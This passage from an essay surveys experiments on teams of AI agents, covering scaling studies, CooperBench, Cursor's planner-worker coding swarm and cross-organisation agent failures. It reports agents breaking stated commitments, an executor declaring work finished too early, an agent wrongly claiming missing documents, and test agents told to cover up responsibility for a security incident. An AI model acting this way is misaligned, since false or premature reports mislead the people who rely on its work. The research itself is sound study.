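*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which gave every team the same total computing budget as a single agent so that teams could not outperform it just by reading more. The experiment used nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: agents that never communicated, agents that debated as equals, agents under an orchestrator, and agents with both an orchestrator and direct contact with each other. With six sets of tasks, this made 260 combinations.

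| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | about 55% |
| Finding information on many websites | 32% | 35% | about 21% |
| Office tasks with many software tools | 63% | 66% | about 56% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

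Averaged over all of these, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results differed between the financial and Minecraft tasks because their steps depend on each other to different degrees. To analyse a merger, one agent can read the regulators' news, another the company's filings and a third the effects on operations, and none has to wait for the others. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. An orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the first two had nothing useful to do. In longer Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the state left by the previous one, so dividing them only adds messages. Brooks made the same distinction between harvesting wheat and writing an operating system.

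Messages left agents fewer tokens for other work because they came out of a fixed budget. Across the experiment, an attempt used about 4,800 tokens on average. A single agent spread them over 7.2 turns, or about 670 tokens a turn, and a team with an orchestrator spread them over 27.7 turns, or about 170 a turn. Kim and colleagues estimated from averages for small teams that doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. Doubling the agents more than quadruples the number of possible pairs. In a separate trial with up to nine agents, teams of the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and an orchestrated team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

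Kim and colleagues also found that agents that never communicated amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra computing that failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller. Teams without communication failed 63% of tasks and a single agent 53%, while a team with an orchestrator failed about as often as the single agent. The study's design also prevented teams without communication from correcting errors, because a program joined their answers without comparing them. An orchestrator that reads the answers catches some mistakes. It cut the rate at which agents overlooked earlier information from 16–25% for a single agent to about 8%.

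The best-supported result is that adding agents tended to make performance worse once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks in a set by itself, because there was less to gain and messages still took up the budget. The researchers' model of these effects picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back to test it. But 4,800 tokens is a very small budget compared with what agents use when they work for hours. With a larger budget, a team loses less of its thinking time to messages, so the results are a better guide to which tasks suit a team than to how much a team can achieve.

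### Failures between agents

Kim and colleagues sorted errors using a list of failures that Mert Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley had already drawn up. The list has 14 entries in three groups: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Most managers would recognise these problems, since a team of people can also have unclear roles, misunderstand each other or finish without checking the work.

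*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases that fit the list, both from teams of agents estimating the probability of an event. In one team, agents criticised each other's estimates, and the only agent with the correct view gave it up under pressure from the rest. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without noticing that the earlier ones had supplied hardly any evidence. These are single cases, so they don't show how common such failures are.

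*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested misunderstandings on a larger scale, using 652 programming tasks based on 12 real software projects. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same program, in places where their changes were likely to interfere. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. Software then merged the two versions and tested both features.

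Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent writing both features. In a smaller trial with 46 easier tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had the same independent chance of getting its part right, the two-agent result would imply success rates of 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The steeper fall suggests that each added agent also made the others' work harder, though 46 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

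The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced how often both agents edited the same lines, especially when an agent sent a plan at the start, but pairs that could communicate passed no more tasks than pairs that could not. In one failure the agents divided up the lines of code correctly but never discussed which values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% an agent received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner were doing nothing, in 32% an agent did not do what it had said it would do, and in 26% the message itself was missing or unclear.

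Khatua and colleagues contrast this with human teams, in which they expect extra members to help. Their experiment did not test this general claim about teamwork, and Brooks's late software projects are evidence against it. The test was also harder than most programming jobs in one respect, because neither agent could see the other's code until both had finished, whereas real teams merge their changes often and find conflicts early.

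### From equal agents to planners and workers

Cursor's engineers let their agents see each other's code, and still had to reorganise them several times. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) describes an attempt to have hundreds of agents write a web browser. At first all the agents had equal status. They used a shared file to see what the others were doing and claim tasks, and each agent had to lock the file while updating it. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, so 20 agents produced only as much as two or three would have. When Lin's team removed the locks, the agents chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts.

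Lin's fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes how the team next divided the work among a planner, an executor to carry out the plan, workers, and a judge who decided whether the job was done. This worked much better, but each cycle had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan could not change as the agents learned more. The team then let the executor plan as well. Because it had to plan, supervise, review and merge at once, it stopped giving out tasks, did the work itself and declared the job finished too early, much as overloaded human managers often do.

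In the version that worked, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can delegate parts of the goal to subplanners, which can delegate further. Each worker takes a single task, without context on the wider project, and does not communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a note covering what it did, any concerns and where it departed from instructions. Lin's team had also used one agent to check and merge all the code, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

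The result is a hierarchy, but it differs from a company's in how workers share information. They depend on each other's code and never exchange messages, but each can read the current version of the whole program. This gives them much of the information that a human organisation would have to pass through committees and meetings.

Removing the checker meant accepting mistakes. When the system required every change to be completely correct, one small error could halt everything while many agents rushed to fix it. Lin's team let errors through, found that their number stayed small and steady, and suggested a final round of repairs before any release. The system ran for a week without human help, wrote more than a million lines of code, and made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. According to Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, about 2,000 agents worked at once at the busiest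 point.

Lin never meant the browser for public use and expected it to have faults. His account also doesn't separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of better models, because the team changed both. The team began with Claude Opus 4.5 and moved to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, which Lin found better at following instructions over long periods. Still, the failure of the equal agents is informative, because a lack of assigned responsibility was enough to stall them even though they had no status to defend and no reason to avoid hard work.

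### Newer models and larger swarms

Kim and colleagues and CooperBench tested models from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. Better models should write clearer briefs and more often do what they tell other agents they will do, which would make working together easier. But they can also do more alone, so if the 45% threshold holds, using a team will waste computing on many tasks where it used to help. Teams would remain useful for tasks too large or too difficult for one agent, and better models would let teams complete more of those.

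The largest swarm known to have produced a correct and important result did a task of that kind. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 each sent only about three messages an hour, though they could write a page in seconds. Mathematics also suits swarms because agents can try many separate approaches to a proof and a program can then check the finished argument, which can keep one agent's mistake out of the final result. Few offices have a program that can check whether work such as a marketing plan is correct.

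*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The agents worked for different people or organisations, and each had documents and passwords that the others could not see. The 488 scenarios included legal work, customer service and contract negotiations, and in every one an agent needed something from another to succeed.

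Each agent could look up the others in a directory, but usually contacted another agent only if the instructions named who held the missing document. In one legal case, an agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report or a set of sales data, although agents in the directory held both. Lead agents often submitted their work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

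No agent in any of the runs returned to the original source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but if one wrongly reported that it could not access a website, the others accepted this and stopped trying. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a group is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the system itself does the checking.

Shekkizhar's scenarios were designed to expose failures, so the runs do not show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The newer agents in them trusted their partners too readily, whereas agents in CooperBench often carried on as if they had not heard what their partners told them. Khatua and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models to distrust statements they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful with teammates. In both experiments the agents could not see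 each other's work, so they had no easy way to tell which claims to believe. Letting agents inspect a shared record, as Cursor's workers could, would help more than making them generally more trusting or more suspicious.

### Are agents different in kind from employees?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that AI agents will not repeat the history of human organisations, in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever one AI is and too little to what many copies could do together. A company can't duplicate its best engineer, but it could run as many copies of an excellent AI engineer as its computing power allowed, or copy a whole team that worked well. An AI chief executive could take in far more of what was happening in the company than a person could, and send out copies of itself to oversee the work.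 Each copy could share what it learned with all the others.

Copying AI agents already largely avoids one cause of Brooks's law, which holds partly because newcomers need training. Training a copy takes almost no time, because it starts with all the original's skill and a developer can give it everything the original has read about the project. A company can shut the copies down as soon as the job ends. But Brooks also blamed the extra communication and the need to divide the work again each time people are added. Cursor's 20 equal agents needed no training and still got in each other's way. Copies also diverge once they begin separate tasks. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents' understanding of their situation overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

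Shared training is useful because every copy understands instructions in the same way, but it also gives them the same blind spots. If five agents vote on a question that each gets right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the company pays five times as much for the accuracy of one agent. Real models fall between these two cases. The comparison that Kuhle cited found that even different models often give the same wrong answer, and two copies of one model are likely to agree more often than different models do.

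Mixing models, an obvious remedy, has not worked well so far. When Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web searches, those with an orchestrator did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up entirely of the strong model, and those that debated did only 2 points better. The weaker members' lower ability outweighed the benefit of variety. Giving copies of a strong model different evidence, or testing their answers with a separate program, avoids that loss of ability.

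Agents avoid much of the cost of reading each other's work, but that cost still grows with the square of their number. If 100 agents each write a report of 2,000 tokens, one orchestrator has to read 200,000 tokens, which was the most that Anthropic's lead agent could hold in its context window in 2025. If all 100 agents read each other's reports, they read about 20 million tokens in total. With 1,000 agents, the total is about 2 billion. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $2,000, or $2 per agent, which is much less than the cost of an hour's meeting for 1,000 people.

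The harder problem is picking out what matters. Each of the 1,000 agents would have about two million tokens of reports to read, of which perhaps a page or two would matter to its task. Ackoff's managers had the same trouble with their 600-page stock report. Models can take in more text than before, and they will probably get better at finding the relevant parts. Until they do, an organisation of agents has to decide who reads what, and dividing agents into planners and workers, as Cursor does, is one way to do that.

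Agents also have no careers, so they avoid an obstacle to coordination that better technology never removed for people. At Alpha, competition for promotion kept consultants from sharing their expertise through Lotus Notes. Agents have no such reason to hold back what they know, and a company that owns all its agents can instruct them to share everything. This is probably the strongest part of Patel's argument. But agents can still be unreliable, and in CooperBench they broke promises even though they weren't rivals.

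Even without personal ambitions, agents pursue the goals that people set for them. If Ackoff's department store gave one agent to its pricing manager and another to its buyer, and told each to hit its own target, the two would probably cut the order to nothing, faster than the managers would. A single owner can fix this by changing the targets, but separate owners cannot, because a buyer and a supplier want different prices. Some of Shekkizhar's agents had private instructions to cover up who was responsible for a security incident, while another agent held the only evidence. The agents that bargained in earlier experiments also had opposed interests. Copying, shared training and fast reading do not remove opposed interests, and an agent that sees more of the other side's records might use them to bargain harder.

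### The forecasters who expected too little

The weaknesses in these experiments could disappear quickly. In October 2026, the AI writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else, including AI experts, had expected too little. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, were furthest off. The superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but even he forecast a score of only 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and models reached 94% by September.

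These numbers are evidence against the argument that AI will disappoint because Stein's management information systems and Covisint did. The computers of 1959 could not have done what Stein promised, but agents may not keep the faults they had in 2025. Vague briefs, forgotten locks and broken promises look like shortcomings of particular models, and the record Todd describes suggests developers will fix many of them sooner than most people expect.

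But Todd scored forecasts of what AI can do and how much it sells, whereas Leavitt and Whisler, Malone and Hagel forecast how organisations would change. Someone could have been too cautious about the technology in 2025 and still be too optimistic about how fast companies will reorganise around it. Stronger models will not by themselves let two agents do two steps at once when one depends on the other, or make a supplier's agent aim for a lower price.
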